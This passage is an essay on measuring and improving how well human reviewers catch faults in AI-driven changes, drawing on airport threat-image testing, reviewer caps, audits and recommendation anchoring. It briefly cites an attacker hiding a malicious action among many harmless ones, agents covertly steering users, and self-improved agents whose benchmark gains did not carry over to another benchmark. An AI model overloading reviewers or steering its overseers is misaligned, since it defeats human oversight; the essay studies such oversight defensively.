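For years, airports have tested security screeners by planting fake threats in their daily work. With *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require such systems. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, a screener at many airports who falls below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

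At the airport they studied, screeners' average hit rate was 88 percent. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34 percent looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65 percent) than in images of bags (8 percent). If screeners had caught every flawed image, their hit rate on the rest would have been about 82 percent ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66). Screeners may also start looking for signs of a fake instead of weapons.

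The shop can likewise plant bad changes without warning, give reviewers prompt feedback and try to make the changes realistic. If every planted change comes from a new account or arrives on a Monday, reviewers will learn to spot the planted changes by the account or the day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, recommends keeping the set of planted faults secret and replacing it regularly.

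Code review differs from baggage screening in other ways. A screener decides within seconds, and an alarm leads to a quick search of the bag. A code reviewer may need ten minutes and usually wants to question the author, so the test needs someone who can play the author convincingly. Two competent reviewers can also disagree about whether the assistant's advice is too generous, whereas a gun in a bag is easy to agree on. The experiments on rare targets used images, so their figures are a poor guide to how many faults a code reviewer would miss.

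To test the review of a retrained model, the shop can train a candidate on deliberately mislabelled returns and give Moira Keane the usual packet of evidence, since a reviewer couldn't see a planted fault by reading the weights. The shop should first check that the fault is visible in the packet. The random sample of changed answers may leave it out, and Keane can't reasonably be blamed for missing a fault she had no chance to see.

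### Consent and trust

Planting faults means deceiving colleagues and taking up their time. Reviewing 100 test changes, half with planted faults and half without, would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The shop should tell reviewers in advance that tests will happen, roughly how often, and who will see the results, but not which changes are tests. It should put someone's name on a test change only with that person's permission, and plant faults in other people's projects only if they agree.

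Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so a catch rate measured after warning reviewers probably overstates how many real faults they catch. I think the shop should still warn them and accept the inaccuracy, because reviewers who discover a secret test may stop trusting the authors they work with.

How an organization uses the results matters at least as much as the test itself. If reviewers' pay depends on how many planted faults they catch, their easiest response is to reject more changes or tell colleagues which ones are planted. Results for the whole team are usually enough to show whether the approval step works. A reviewer who needs training should be told privately and be able to dispute a planted fault that was badly made.

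Researchers have also reduced the low-prevalence effect by telling people, falsely, that they had missed targets. An employer who did this would give reviewers good reason to disbelieve the real results.

### Remedies for a low catch rate

Showing reviewers their results may help them catch more faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had done, and caught 51 percent in the second. No group went without the results, so practice could explain some of the gain. The extra care may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made the low-prevalence effect larger, perhaps because most of it confirmed that nothing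 was wrong. The shop should give reviewers feedback on planted faults and real incidents, but not routine confirmations.

*Capping the number of changes per reviewer* addresses the overload that turns approval into a formality. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as the queue grows. Sending more risky actions for review improved safety up to a point and then reduced it, and an attacker could hide a malicious action among many harmless ones. The simulation used only 125 actions and assumed that the reviewer tires, so it can't show where a team should set the cap. The shop could try two caps and compare the hit rates. Changes above the cap have to wait or qualify for automatic promotion, because passing them to the same tired reviewer would bring back the overload.

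*Smaller changes* give a reviewer less to read, but the evidence that they help reviewers catch more faults is thin. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study worked on single functions and still missed most of the faults. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people half a display at a time did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Splitting a change with one fault into ten parts also leaves nine sound ones, so a smaller share of the changes a reviewer reads are faulty. Small changes are still worthwhile because they are easier to undo.

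*Testing a claim against outside data* can reveal faults that careful reading would not. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agents that had improved themselves on a benchmark. Eleven had a higher average success rate on that benchmark than the original version, but six of those 11 did worse than the original on a different benchmark. Two of the six lost no more than 0.2 points. A reviewer who saw only the first set of scores would have had no reason to reject any of the six. The shop's reviewers could ask for results on questions from another sales channel before accepting that a new prompt gives better advice in general.

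Auditing a random sample of changes after release can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant as a test. The auditor needs more time than the first reviewer and shouldn't see the first verdict. If an audit of 300 approved changes finds no harmful one, the team can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are harmful (0.99^300 is about 0.05), provided that the auditor would have recognised a harmful change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers the untested hypothesis that, at high volume, auditing a sample of tightly limited automatic changes would catch more faults than approving each change. An audit comes too late to prevent harm that a rollback can't undo.

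### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who see an AI's recommendation first tend to follow it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation.

Wang and colleagues used this procedure in November 2026 to evaluate EvoAudit, a system that studies past runs of self-improving agents and proposes better rules for future runs. Eight experts each reviewed four proposals. For each one, they first read the existing rule and the evidence about its problems, and submitted the direction they would take. They then saw EvoAudit's proposal and judged its evidence, whether it addressed the problem and whether it should be tested. One proposal was to break ties between equally good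 versions by choosing the one that had got worse at the fewest tasks.

Across the four proposals, the eight experts had already chosen the same direction as EvoAudit 24 times and approved the proposal for testing 27 times, averaging 6 and 6.75 experts per proposal. At least three approvals therefore came from experts who hadn't initially chosen EvoAudit's direction. Those experts may have recognised a better idea or deferred to the recommendation.

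The procedure did not measure any gain in accuracy. No comparison group saw the proposals first, and none of the four proposals contained a planted fault that should have led the experts to reject it. The revised rules later produced better agents than the method they replaced, which is evidence about the quality of the proposals but little evidence about the experts' judgement.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers some support for this idea, citing experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI when the design made them think first. The shop could test the idea on its own reviewers by hiding the AI's recommendation for a random half of the planted changes until they had recorded a verdict, then comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates between the two halves.

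### When the catch rate stays low

The shop can use the expected-loss rule to set the pass mark for reviewers. For the refund limit, review and delay cost $100 per change, and one change in 100 would lose the shop $50,000. Review therefore covers its cost only if reviewers stop at least 20 percent of harmful changes (0.01 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $100). The pass mark is higher once the shop counts the good changes that reviewers refuse.

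If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the whole interval is well above 20 percent and the shop should keep the review. If they catch 15, the interval runs from 19 to 44 percent, so the shop should plant more faults before deciding. If they catch four, it runs from 3 to 19 percent, and the review isn't worth keeping as it stands. The shop should then try a change, such as a lighter workload, better evidence or a reviewer who knows the subject, and test again with new faults.

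If the rate is still too low after the repair, the shop has three choices:

- **Remove the step** if the possible harm is small and a rollback would undo it. The records should then call the release automatic.
- **Narrow it** if reviewers catch some kinds of fault well. Those in the earlier example could keep reviewing refunds and advice while someone else checked the training data.
- **Replace it** if the harm could be serious, for example with a new automatic test, a cap on refunds or a specialist whose own catch rate the shop has measured.

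A review that catches few bad changes may still help colleagues learn, and authors may take more care because somebody will read their work. The shop can keep the review for those reasons, as long as it doesn't count the review as protection against harmful changes.

A law or contract sometimes requires a person's approval even if that person can't do what the rule expects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 comparison by Green of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions those policies gave them. When the reviewer can't do the job, the shop should keep the required approval and add a control that works. If it can't find one, it should hold back any change that could do serious, irreversible harm.
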